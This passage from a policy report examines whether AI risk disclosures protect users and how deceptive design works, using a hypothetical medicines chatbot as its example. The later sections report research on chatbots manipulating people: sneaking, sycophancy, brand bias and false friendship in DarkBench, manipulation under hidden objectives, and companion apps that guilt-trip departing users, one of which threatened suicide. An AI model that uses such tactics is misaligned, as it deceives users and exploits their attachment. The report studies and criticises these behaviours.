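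The accord also gives no test of independence. This is the main criticism that Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, makes in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). She argues that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour, because the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a company's controls could assess them, and a narrow audit could pass for a broad endorsement. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins and independent review of the auditors' work.

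Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain customers if the government adopted her proposals, which is a reason to be wary of her emphasis on accreditation. But her central point is right, and it can be checked against the accord's terms. Anthropic could presumably meet its deadline by naming Accenture, METR or a little-known small firm, and those choices would deserve very different amounts of trust.

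Even a voluntary promise puts some pressure on companies, because journalists can ask each one on 1 January whom it has hired, and a company that has hired nobody will have to explain why. The answer would be far more useful if each company also published the audit's scope and criteria, the auditor's fee terms and other business with the company, and the report's due date.

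## When telling people about a risk works

Carrier's fourth premise was that plain warnings help users choose well. New York City's notices to job candidates rest on the same idea. Researchers have studied whether such notices help people when used in drug adverts, contracts, financial advice and, more recently, chatbots.

### Five links between a warning and a safer choice

An effective disclosure is one that people notice, understand and can act on when they decide. It works like a chain, and it can break at any of five links. Suppose the medicines chatbot displays a notice telling patients to check every dose with a pharmacist:

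- Shown: the notice appears on the patient's screen, and not only in a document on the company's website.
- Noticed: she reads it before her eyes move on to the answer.
- Understood: she realises that an "error" could mean a dangerous dose.
- Relevant to a choice she really has: she can reach a pharmacist before the next pill is due.
- Acted on: she rings the pharmacist.

Each link is a share of the people who got past the one before, so the shares multiply:

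share protected = shown × noticed × understood × has a choice × acts

Suppose the company shows the notice to every patient and every patient can reach a pharmacist. If 60% notice it, half of those understand it and 40% of those act, the notice protects 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12% of patients. The other 88% are as exposed as before. At night, when perhaps only half of patients could find an open pharmacy, the share protected falls to 6%.

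The multiplication also limits what a better design can gain by improving only one step. If everybody noticed the warning, the 12% would rise to 20%. If everybody who noticed it understood it, the figure would be 24%, and if everybody who understood it acted, it would be 30%. These limits are a good reason not to count an untested warning as a safeguard.

Even 12% may overstate the notice's effect. People who read notices are probably more careful than average, and some of them would have rung the pharmacist anyway. To measure what the notice adds, researchers have to compare people who saw it with similar people who didn't.

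### What ForHumanity wants people to know

Carrier says on Pondering AI that he would give people short pop-up warnings at the moment of use but keep the full terms and conditions for anyone who wants to read them or show them to a lawyer. He expects companies with fair terms to show them off, and customers to reward those companies for it.

The timing is sensible because, as Carrier's interviewer Kimberly Nevala pointed out, a warning at the start of a session may wear off as the conversation continues. A patient who has chatted about hay fever for ten minutes may have forgotten the notice by the time she asks about her blood thinner. A notice triggered by that question would reach her when she needs it.

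Deciding how much to tell her is harder. The disclosure that ForHumanity recommended to NIST would cover "all Residual Risk". A pop-up listing every risk would not be short, so the charity's requests for brevity and completeness conflict. Carrier thinks drug advertising in the United States has already shown how to do both.

### The model: side effects in drug adverts

FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023), the final rule for television and radio, sets standards for a "major statement" of a drug's main side effects and of the people who should not take it. None of these standards fixes a share of the airtime, although Carrier says the FDA makes drug companies spend half of a one-minute commercial on side effects. The FDA's guide to the rule describes the statement as a selection and "not a listing of every risk". Companies can leave out the other risks if they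 tell viewers where to find the full prescribing information. ForHumanity therefore bases its model for disclosing all residual risk on commercials that have to disclose only the main risks.

Congress decided in 2007 that the statement must be clear, conspicuous and neutral. The FDA took until November 2023 to finish defining those words, and gave companies another year to comply. It set five standards:

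1. The statement uses language that ordinary consumers readily understand.
2. The volume, articulation and pace make it at least as easy to follow as the rest of the advert.
3. On television, viewers hear the risks and read the same words on screen at the same time.
4. The size, style, contrast and position of the text make it easy to read.
5. No sounds or images are likely to interfere with comprehension.

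Most of these standards would suit a chatbot, whose warning could at least be as legible as the answer beside it. Some evidence also supports the standards. In the FDA's experiment, people understood the risks better when they heard and read them at the same time. But neither cheerful pictures nor pictures that conflicted with the spoken risks measurably reduced their understanding. The agency still kept its standard on interference, citing other research on distraction.

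The rule aims to help consumers "notice, attend to, and understand" the risks, but that aim doesn't include changing what they do. The FDA estimates that the rule will cost about $218 million over ten years, and describes the benefits without putting a number on them. So the rule is a useful guide to making a warning understandable, but weak evidence that people who understand a warning make better choices.

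### How a longer list can sound safer

The five standards also don't address a problem that Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017) found in six experiments with 3,059 Americans, reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*. In the first experiment, 804 people listened to a real advert for the antidepressant Cymbalta. One group heard all 78 seconds, and the other heard a version three seconds shorter that left out mentions of nausea, dry mouth and constipation.

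People who heard the full list of side effects judged them less severe, at 5.43 on a seven-point scale against 5.62, but remembered more of the serious ones, 3.18 on average against 2.78. A company that tested only what people remembered would have concluded that the longer advert was the better warning.

The likely explanation is that people average the items on a list when they ought to add them up:

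perceived severity = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here s is how bad each item seems and w is the weight a person gives it. Suppose the chatbot's notice lists dangerous doses, which a patient scores at 9 out of 10, and leaked prescriptions, which she scores at 7. With equal weights, the average is 8. If the company adds typing errors and slow replies, which she scores at 1 each, the average drops to 4.5, even though she now knows about more problems. If she gave each serious item five times the weight of a minor one, the average would be about 6.8.

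The last experiment tested this way of shifting the weights, using text about an invented sleeping drug. Readers rated the severity at 5.52 when all the side effects looked the same, and at 5.85 when the text listed only the serious ones. When the text listed them all but showed the serious ones in large red type and the minor ones in ordinary black, the rating was 5.84, so emphasis removed the dilution without leaving out any side effects.

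People don't average as crudely as the formula does, and the differences were only 0.2 to 0.4 points. The paper also claims that longer lists make drugs more attractive, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes mainly from an indirect calculation based on two findings, that the longer list lowered perceived severity and that people who saw a drug as less severe tended to like it more. No one in the experiments had to decide whether to take a drug.

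Still, the results are a reason not to put every remaining risk into one list, which is roughly what the US government now wants for drug adverts. A fact sheet from HHS, the US health department, calls the option of leaving out the full risks a "loophole" that the FDA created in 1997. Regulatory Focus' *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* gives December 2026 as the expected date for a proposal to close it. Eglovitch (2026), in *Experts*, reports specialists' warnings that closing it could amount to a ban, because airtime is expensive, and that many consumers would struggle to follow the adverts. If minor risks dilute serious ones, fuller adverts could also make drugs sound safer. The chatbot's maker would do better to show the two or three worst risks prominently and keep the complete list one click away.

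### Who opens the small print

Carrier is right that terms and conditions don't inform users. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. If two in a thousand customers open an agreement, it can protect at most 0.2% of them, however well it is written.

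A pop-up ensures that the company shows the warning, but people who have dismissed the same box fifty times will stop reading it. If 50 answers per million are dangerous, a notice on every answer would be a false alarm 19,999 times out of 20,000. Suppose the dangerous answers all concern doses, and 2% of questions are about doses. A notice on only those answers would be right once in 400 times. Most notices would still be false alarms, but a patient would see one fiftieth as many and have more reason to take each one seriously.

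### Information that people can't use

People may understand a disclosure and still not know what to do about it, as *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) demonstrated. In its experiment, volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

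Advisers who gained from accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 when the guesser didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when the guesser did. The advisers apparently felt freer to exaggerate once the guessers had been warned, and may also have expected them to discount the advice. The warned guessers didn't discount it enough, and they earned less than those who didn't know about the conflict of interest.

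The guessers knew which way the advice leaned but not how far. Someone who reads that Accenture is a large customer of Anthropic has the same difficulty with Accenture's evaluation, because they can't tell from that fact how much to correct the verdict. A regulator could use the same fact to choose another evaluator.

Disclosure can lower people's trust in advice and still make them more likely to follow it. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private. A patient using a chatbot alone may feel little of this pressure, but might feel it if their doctor had recommended the chatbot.

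### Warnings that an AI may be wrong

Experiments on AI warnings measure different things under similar names. Belief is whether a person thinks a particular statement is true, trust is their confidence in the system, and behaviour is what they do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review from June 2026, makes a related distinction, sorting studies by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. It lists several studies that measured reliance but not whether people checked the answer, although most warnings include an instruction to check.

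Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a familiar warning on 186 medical students. Each student read three deliberately ambiguous cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. The student then saw an argument for the other diagnosis, attributed to ChatGPT, and could switch. For one group, a prominent notice read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students switched 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

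The title is stronger than the trial's evidence supports. Even without a warning, the students rejected the AI's advice about 85% of the time, so a warning could not have made them much more cautious. The result was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have roughly halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. And since both diagnoses were plausible, switching was not necessarily a mistake.

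Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people recruited online questions with right answers. Each person answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. The participants answered alone, saw advice generated by GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose good and bad advice equally often. For one group, they added a sentence reminding people to verify the information.

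To score the results, they looked at cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice:

appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. On the logic questions, the reminder raised the ratio significantly, but two more elaborate measures, highlighting uncertain words and withholding the final answer, did not. On the jars, none of the three helped. The reminder didn't significantly improve people's final answers on either task. Across all groups, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36% to 46% after the advice, but it would have reached 62% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

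A better ratio can also hide a bad trade. Suppose 1,000 patients each disagree with the medicines chatbot about something. The chatbot is right in 960 cases and the patient in 40. With invented figures for how often patients give way, a general warning might have these effects:

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who follow good advice | 80% of 960 = 768 | 70% of 960 = 672 |
| Patients who follow bad advice | 60% of 40 = 24 | 50% of 40 = 20 |
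| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.33 | 1.40 |

The warning stops four patients from following bad advice and leads 96 to reject good advice. It is worthwhile only if following bad advice does more than 24 times as much harm as rejecting good advice. That could well be true of advice about a blood thinner, but probably not of advice about a hay fever tablet. As chatbots become more accurate, a warning that makes people doubt everything equally will stop fewer patients from following bad advice and lead more to reject good advice.

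Expressing doubt about a particular answer is more promising. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, gave 404 people medical questions and answers from an AI search engine. When the answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with the AI less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect. This approach depends on the system identifying its doubtful answers. A chatbot that is confidently wrong about a dose would give no warning.

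People might learn about a risk better from experience than from a notice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In the first two, participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for the correct answer every time, half the time or never in the first four conversations, then measured how much participants relied on it in the fifth.

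Across the experiments, people who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely on a helpful chatbot 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, a chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive. They didn't test warnings, but their results suggest that feedback on specific answers could be a useful alternative. If a pharmacist finds a wrong answer in the monthly sample, the company could tell the patient who received it. Few patients would be told, but they would get evidence that a standing notice can't give them.

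Training doesn't fully protect people from AI errors either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT, which about 70% used. Doctors whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free ones. Because all 44 had taken the course, the trial can't show how much it helped. But the doctors were still vulnerable after 20 hours of teaching, so a one-line warning under a chat window is unlikely to protect their patients.

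### Labels on AI-made content

Readers who see a text labeled as AI-written learn where it came from, but have to judge for themselves whether that matters. In the survey experiment behind *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), people who saw an AI label on a text about a proposed policy thought the text was less accurate and were less interested in the policy. Their support for the policy and their concern about online misinformation did not change significantly.

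Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some that the author was an AI model, some that it was a human expert, and others nothing about the author. Almost 95% of the people who saw a label believed it. The arguments shifted opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that shift, people's judgements of accuracy or their willingness to share the message. Readers had the argument in front of them, and knowing who wrote it gave them no particular reason to reject it.

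Labels that warn of harm seem to be more useful than labels that only identify a post as AI-made. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which both kinds made people believe misleading posts less, but the AI-made label hardly changed whether they intended to engage with a post. Warnings that a post could mislead were better suited to discouraging people from sharing it.

The same summary describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims that came with those images. But the labels also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims that carried the label. People seem to have treated a missing label as a sign of truth. The targeted notices suggested above could have the same effect, since patients may assume that someone has checked every answer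 that lacks a notice. The chatbot's maker should therefore also test how much people trust the unmarked answers.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some US states require a simpler disclosure. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a person. California has had a similar rule for users known to be minors since January 2026.

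People can behave very differently when they learn that they are talking to a machine. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues had a chatbot or a human worker make sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as well as a skilled worker. When it identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. The disclosure changed behaviour because it told customers something new and they could act on it by hanging up. It is less clear that it protected them, because the offer was the same either way, though they may still have had a right to know.

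This trial is poor evidence about three-hourly reminders. Someone who has confided in a companion app for months usually knows it is software, and the reminder does not give her anyone else to talk to. If lawmakers want to reduce emotional dependence, they should test whether reminders change how long people use the app and how they feel afterwards.

### The case against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, both law professors, would not be surprised by most of these results. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that laws requiring disclosure to ordinary people usually fail and that lawmakers should stop relying on them. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

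1. A mandate works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it well, and people read it, understand it and use it. Failure at any point is enough to defeat it.
2. Most people don't want to study unfamiliar and complicated decisions, and many lack the reading or number skills to do so.
3. Shorter forms don't solve this, because a complicated choice remains complicated when someone describes it briefly.
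4. Each new disclosure competes with all the others. Fifty half-minute notices a day would take 25 minutes to read.
5. Lawmakers like disclosure because it costs the state little and few people object to it, so it displaces rules that would work better. It can also give companies a defence when a customer complains.

The evidence on licences and AI warnings supports much of this argument, but the third step is too sweeping. The FDA's experiment and the red type in Sivanathan and Kakkar's experiment show that presentation can change what people understand, even when the choice stays difficult. A mandate that helps 12% of people may also be worth having if it is cheap and doesn't replace anything better.

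One reply is that disclosures also have readers besides users. ForHumanity's advice to NIST included businesses that buy AI systems from others, and a hospital's buyer has more time and expertise than a patient. Few job applicants will recalculate HackerRank's impact ratios, but anyone who does can find the mistakes. Suppose each of 10,000 readers has an independent one in a thousand chance of spotting a serious problem. Only about ten would spot it, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. If that person is a journalist or a lawyer, the other readers may benefit too.

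Ben-Shahar and Schneider are mainly concerned with ordinary people making unfamiliar choices, so this reply limits their conclusion more than it refutes it. It also gives companies a good reason to supplement the short warning that patients see with a complete list of risks, including test methods and error rates for experts.

Another reply is that disclosure improves the company that has to write it. ForHumanity told NIST that a provider can't disclose its remaining risks without having fully considered them. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) gives this idea some support. Advisers in the study who knew they would have to disclose a conflict of interest often chose to avoid one.

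Evidence from real markets is more mixed. In 1998 Los Angeles County began making restaurants display their hygiene grades. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores then rose and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) traced the apparent fall in illness to a regional salmonella outbreak that had raised admissions before the grades appeared, so the grades may have improved scores without making anyone safer.

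Customers can't be relied on to discipline companies either. Economists have suggested that a few careful shoppers can protect everyone, because a company that wants their business has to offer fair terms to all. Suppose the chatbot's maker sells subscriptions to 1,000 people at a profit of $100 each, and could earn another $5 from each by selling their data. If only two people read the terms and leave, it loses $200 and gains $4,990. About 48 would have to leave before selling the data became unprofitable, and far fewer than that would even open the licence at the rate Bakos and colleagues found.

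A disclosure is more likely to discipline a company if it is specific enough for someone to prove it wrong. A company can print "This chatbot may make mistakes" without testing anything, and then point to those words when a patient sues. But it has to count the dangerous answers before it can state that about 50 in a million contain a dangerous dose. If the true figure is 500, a journalist, a hospital or a court can hold the company to what it wrote.

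## Deceptive design and misleading disclosure

Honest warnings often fail because people overlook them or can't act on them. Some companies profit when that happens and can design the screen to make it more likely. Deceptive design, also called dark patterns, is interface design that misleads or obstructs people to steer them into choices they would not otherwise make. A warning is part of the interface, so a company can use one deceptively even if every word of it is true.

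### Persuasion, nudges and tricks

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for what he called "tricks used in websites and apps", according to *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019). One of his examples is confirmshaming, which uses shame to steer a choice. The maker of the medicines chatbot could do this by labelling the button that declines a subscription "No thanks, I don't care about my health".

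An advert that lists what a subscription includes is ordinary persuasion, because patients can weigh its reasons and reject them. A nudge changes how the options appear without hiding or blocking any of them. A helpful nudge moves people towards something they would choose on reflection, such as pill reminders that are on by default and easy to turn off. Bad design confuses people without benefiting the company, like a subscribe button that doesn't work on older phones. A subscription screen is deceptive if the company labels the button "Continue" and charges everyone who presses it.

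Researchers disagree about whether a design must be intended to deceive to count as a dark pattern. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, reserve the term for designers who "knowingly" confuse or manipulate users. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, count any interface that benefits the designer at the user's expense, whatever the intent. They took that definition from a survey of the field, *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021). It suits auditors better because they can inspect an interface but not the designer's intent. It requires them to judge what is good for the user, and a useful check is whether the user would object if someone explained exactly how the interface worked. By that test, most patients would object to the "Continue" button but few would object to the reminders.

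### When refusing is harder than accepting

A common form of deceptive design is asymmetry of choice, which makes one option easy and the other hard. Carrier, speaking on Pondering AI, calls symmetry good design and says US regulators can fine companies for asymmetry. His interviewer gave the example of a cookie banner with a prominent "Accept All" button and several layers of settings for anyone who wants to refuse. Jotwell, a journal in which law professors review each other's work, points out that the button often blocks the page people came to read.

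But some asymmetry protects people. A bank may hold a large first payment to a stranger for a day, so that the customer has time to spot a fraud. A chatbot could reasonably ask twice before it deletes a patient's records. An extra step helps users if:

share of choices made by mistake × cost of a mistake > cost of the step

In a hypothetical example, an extra step catches every mistake and an hour of a patient's time is worth $18. If 3% of patients who press "delete" do so by accident and lose records worth $50 to them, a confirmation box saves an average of $1.50 per deletion and takes three seconds, which are worth 1.5 cents. If 3% of patients who press "cancel subscription" also do so by accident, preventing those mistakes saves less than a cent per cancellation on average, because subscribing again takes only a minute, worth 30 cents. A five-minute cancellation process takes $1.50 worth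 of each patient's time, and some patients will give up and keep paying.

California's privacy regulations set a one-sided rule. A company must not make the more private option longer or harder to reach than the less private one, but it can add extra steps to the less private one. This is a better rule than strict symmetry, although someone has to decide which option is protective. For a subscription, that is usually the option that stops the charges.

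### What the experiments found

Luguri and Strahilevitz measured how much these tricks change what people do. In their first experiment, 1,963 American adults answered questions about privacy and then received an offer of identity-theft protection, free for six months and then for a monthly fee. The service did not exist, but the participants didn't know that. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three designs:

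- The control group could accept or decline on a single screen.
- The mild design offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options". People who chose the second had to say that they did not want to protect their data, and then give a reason.
- The aggressive design added pages about identity theft that people had to sit through before they could refuse, followed by a confusingly worded final question.

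| Design | Share who accepted | Increase over control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11.3% | |
| Mild | 25.8% | 14.5 points |
| Aggressive | 41.9% | 30.6 points |

If neither design deterred anyone who would otherwise have accepted, the mild one caused 56% of its sign-ups (14.5 ÷ 25.8) and the aggressive one caused 73%. A company that cited these sign-ups as proof that customers wanted the service would be wrong about most of those customers.

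The aggressive design made people angry, but the mild one mostly did not. Mild tricks are therefore more worrying, since a company can double its sign-ups without getting many complaints. People with less education were significantly more susceptible to the mild design. In a second experiment, hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were among the most effective techniques. Putting the price in less prominent text roughly doubled acceptance, which is relevant to any warning printed in small grey letters.

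The result on education may not hold for deceptive design in general. *A Systematic Review of User Experiments Measuring the Effects of Dark Patterns* (Schaffner, Heysen and Chetty, 2026) found that these designs consistently changed behaviour across experiments, though by very different amounts. The effects were rarely linked significantly to users' personal characteristics, so regulators shouldn't assume that educated users can protect themselves from these designs.

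In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Midas Nouwens and colleagues (2020) tested how the design of consent banners affects whether people consent. A browser extension showed a small sample of 40 people different banners as they browsed the web. Removing the "reject all" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while offering more detailed choices on that screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The researchers also found that only 11.8% of 680 British websites with popular consent software met minimum conditions they had drawn from European law, so many websites had chosen designs that made refusing harder.

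Changing the screen is more reliable than teaching people to spot manipulative designs, which is not enough to protect them. Schaffner and colleagues report that outside measures to reduce the effects of these designs have mostly failed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which people who recognised a manipulative design said it still influenced them.

### Manipulation in conversation

Chatbot replies can manipulate users through their wording. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts meant to draw out six kinds of bad behaviour and put them to 14 models. Three of the models then judged all the replies, including their own, and human experts checked the judges' accuracy. On average, 48% of replies contained the behaviour being tested. On brand bias, the Gemini judge was more lenient towards Google's models than the other two judges were.

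| Behaviour | Average rate |
|---|---|
| Sneaking: changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention: fostering a false sense of friendship | 77% |
| Harmful generation: producing harmful material | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation: presenting itself as a person | 35% |
| Brand bias: favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
| Sycophancy: dishonestly reinforcing the user's views | 13% |

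Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate, at 30%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had the highest, at 61%. The researchers designed the prompts to provoke manipulative behaviour, so these figures don't show how common it is in ordinary conversations. Harmful generation seems out of place, since a model that writes a scam on request is doing what the user asked, but leaving it out barely changes the average, which becomes 47%. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers tested them without the private instructions that companies add to their products.

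Some newer models do better than their predecessors on a related test. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages, a third written by real ChatGPT users and the rest adapted from real messages. It checked the replies for flattery, invented life experiences, hooks to prolong the conversation and other behaviour that encourages unhealthy attachment. Grok-3 failed 67.3% of the checks, while Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, failed 13.8%. The failure rate of the Claude Opus models fell only from 30.8% to 28.6% between February and September 2026, and that of the DeepSeek and Qwen models stayed at around 60%.

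These rates also overstate how often the problem arises in ordinary use, because the researchers kept messages that had already caused older models to fail. Some of the failures, such as using "we" to refer to humanity, are hardly deceptive. A more serious failure is not telling users they are talking to an AI when they seem to believe otherwise. Even Grok-4.7 failed 53.1% of the checks on this point. Giving models more time to reason did not help, so developers probably have to change what training rewards.

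The instructions a company gives its model can also affect how the model manipulates users. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a hidden objective and had each hold 1,000 four-turn conversations with a user simulated by GPT-4o. An AI judge scored 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10. Four models averaged more than 30 points out of 150. In further tests, DeepSeek-V3.2's tactics changed greatly with its instructions. Because the users were simulated, the scores are weak evidence of how people would respond.

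### Companion apps at the moment of goodbye

AI companions are chatbots that people use as friends or partners. Many of the companies behind them earn more when conversations last longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app.

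On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic. Common ones were suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, implying that the companion would suffer, and hinting at something the user would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, run as a public benefit corporation for wellness, produced no such replies, which shows that a companion app can do without these tactics. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31%.

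In the researchers' records of other chatbots, users said goodbye in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations. If users of the five apps say goodbye as often, about 4% to 9% of all their conversations would include a manipulative farewell.

The researchers tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Participants who received a plain goodbye in return stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. Those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages, while those told that the companion needed them stayed for 42 seconds. De Freitas and colleagues describe the increase in engagement as up to 14-fold. That figure is large mainly because the baseline was so low, and the most effective tactic kept people for about 80 seconds longer than a plain goodbye.

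Curiosity and anger explained why people stayed, while enjoyment and guilt did not, which is more troubling than the time they lost. In a sample of participants who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. Participants had chatted with the bot for only 15 minutes and said goodbye because the experiment required it, so guilt might have a stronger effect on someone who has confided in a companion for a year. The tactics can also hurt the company, since a later experiment found that they made people more inclined to quit the app.

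For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. When one woman wanted to leave a possessive companion on Character.AI, it threatened suicide. Another decided to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. The researchers recruited partly among people who had posted about their experiences, so the study can't establish how common such episodes are. It does describe long attachments that a 15-minute experiment can't reproduce.

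*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may both talk longer and bring up romance.

The apps also use older tricks. Rauh and colleagues signed up for five popular companion apps in November 2025, bought subscriptions, and recorded what they saw. They counted 100 cases in which an app manipulated the choices it offered. In 53 of these, the app made one choice more prominent than the other, typically with a large "subscribe" button and a tiny "X" for declining. An app called Linky put its daily rewards on the subscription screen, so users who came for the reward also saw the sales pitch. The counts depend on what the researchers considered manipulative, and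 the researchers disagreed about eight of the 100 cases.

### Deception that nobody designed

The suicide threat may not have been written by anyone at Character.AI. A model generated the words, and another user had created the companion, basing it on a book character with a mental illness. If deceptive design requires a designer who knowingly misleads people, the threat does not qualify.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) covers both planned manipulation and manipulation that emerges from training. Some of the study's 34 participants held the company responsible, others blamed the model or the user, and many thought that several of them shared the blame.

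Training can make a model manipulative without anyone asking for it. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and Huang and colleagues explain that flattery and claims of special understanding reliably earn good ratings. A company can also select for manipulation after training. Suppose the chatbot's maker tests two versions of its model, and the second tends to answer a goodbye with a question, which makes its conversations 80 seconds longer. The product team sees only the longer conversations, concludes that patients prefer the second version, and releases it. The company chose the measure of success and acted on the result, even though nobody wrote a manipulative line.

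It makes sense to call this deceptive design from the start, because it affects patients in the same way whether or not anyone planned it. Blame should depend more on what the company knew or could easily have found out. A developer that discovers the tendency but keeps it to lengthen sessions has made a deliberate choice, and is more to blame than one that treats it as a defect and removes it. Grok's improvement suggests that these tendencies can be avoided in training, which weakens the excuse that the model simply turned out that way. DarkBench goes too far in saying that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, because testing replies can reveal a bias but not whether the developer intended it.

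### How a true disclosure misleads

A disclosure can mislead without containing a false statement. The simplest way is to bury it in fine print. Carrier accepts that fine print had warned the lawyers who filed ChatGPT's invented citations, but says the warning didn't make them informed users. A company can also delay a disclosure until the user has invested some effort. The companion app Paradot told one of Rauh and colleagues' annotators that it was creating memories. The annotator clicked through to see them, and only then learned that viewing them required an upgrade.

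Marketing can contradict the disclosure, and most people will remember the marketing. Some of the companion apps were marketed as having "infinite" memory, and HiWaifu listed features as free while its fine print limited free use. Other disclosures are too general to warn of any particular risk. "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to a misspelt brand name and a fatal dose, so it gives a patient no reason to be more careful about the dose.

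The company may also write the notice mainly to protect itself legally. A sentence such as "You are responsible for verifying all information" doesn't help a patient verify anything, but it lets the company blame the patient for errors. This is especially unfair when the company advertises the product as a way to avoid calling a pharmacist.

The medicines chatbot's maker could combine all of these faults in one warning, or correct them:

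| | Bad version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Advert | "Expert answers about your medicines, day or night" | "Help with everyday questions about your medicines. Check doses with a pharmacist." |
| When the warning appears | Below the answer, after the patient has paid | Before payment, and again above any answer about a dose |
| Wording | "AI can make mistakes. You are responsible for verifying all information." | "About 1 in 400 of our answers about doses is dangerously wrong. Check this dose before you take it." |
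| Appearance | Small grey type | The same size and contrast as the answer |
| What the patient can do | Press "I understand" | Call a pharmacist or open the approved leaflet |

The 1 in 400 figure comes from the earlier example of notices on answers about doses. A patient who reads it may decide not to use the chatbot for doses, which is probably why a company would prefer the grey line. Given that figure, the company should also ask why it still lets the chatbot compose answers about doses when it could show the leaflet.

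### Three legal tests

Deceptive design is not a single offence. One American law and two European ones set different tests:

| | US FTC Act, Section 5 | EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Most businesses that deal with US consumers | Online platforms, except small ones | Providers and users of AI systems |
| Conduct | A claim, omission or practice likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably | An interface that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs free and informed decisions | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair an informed decision |
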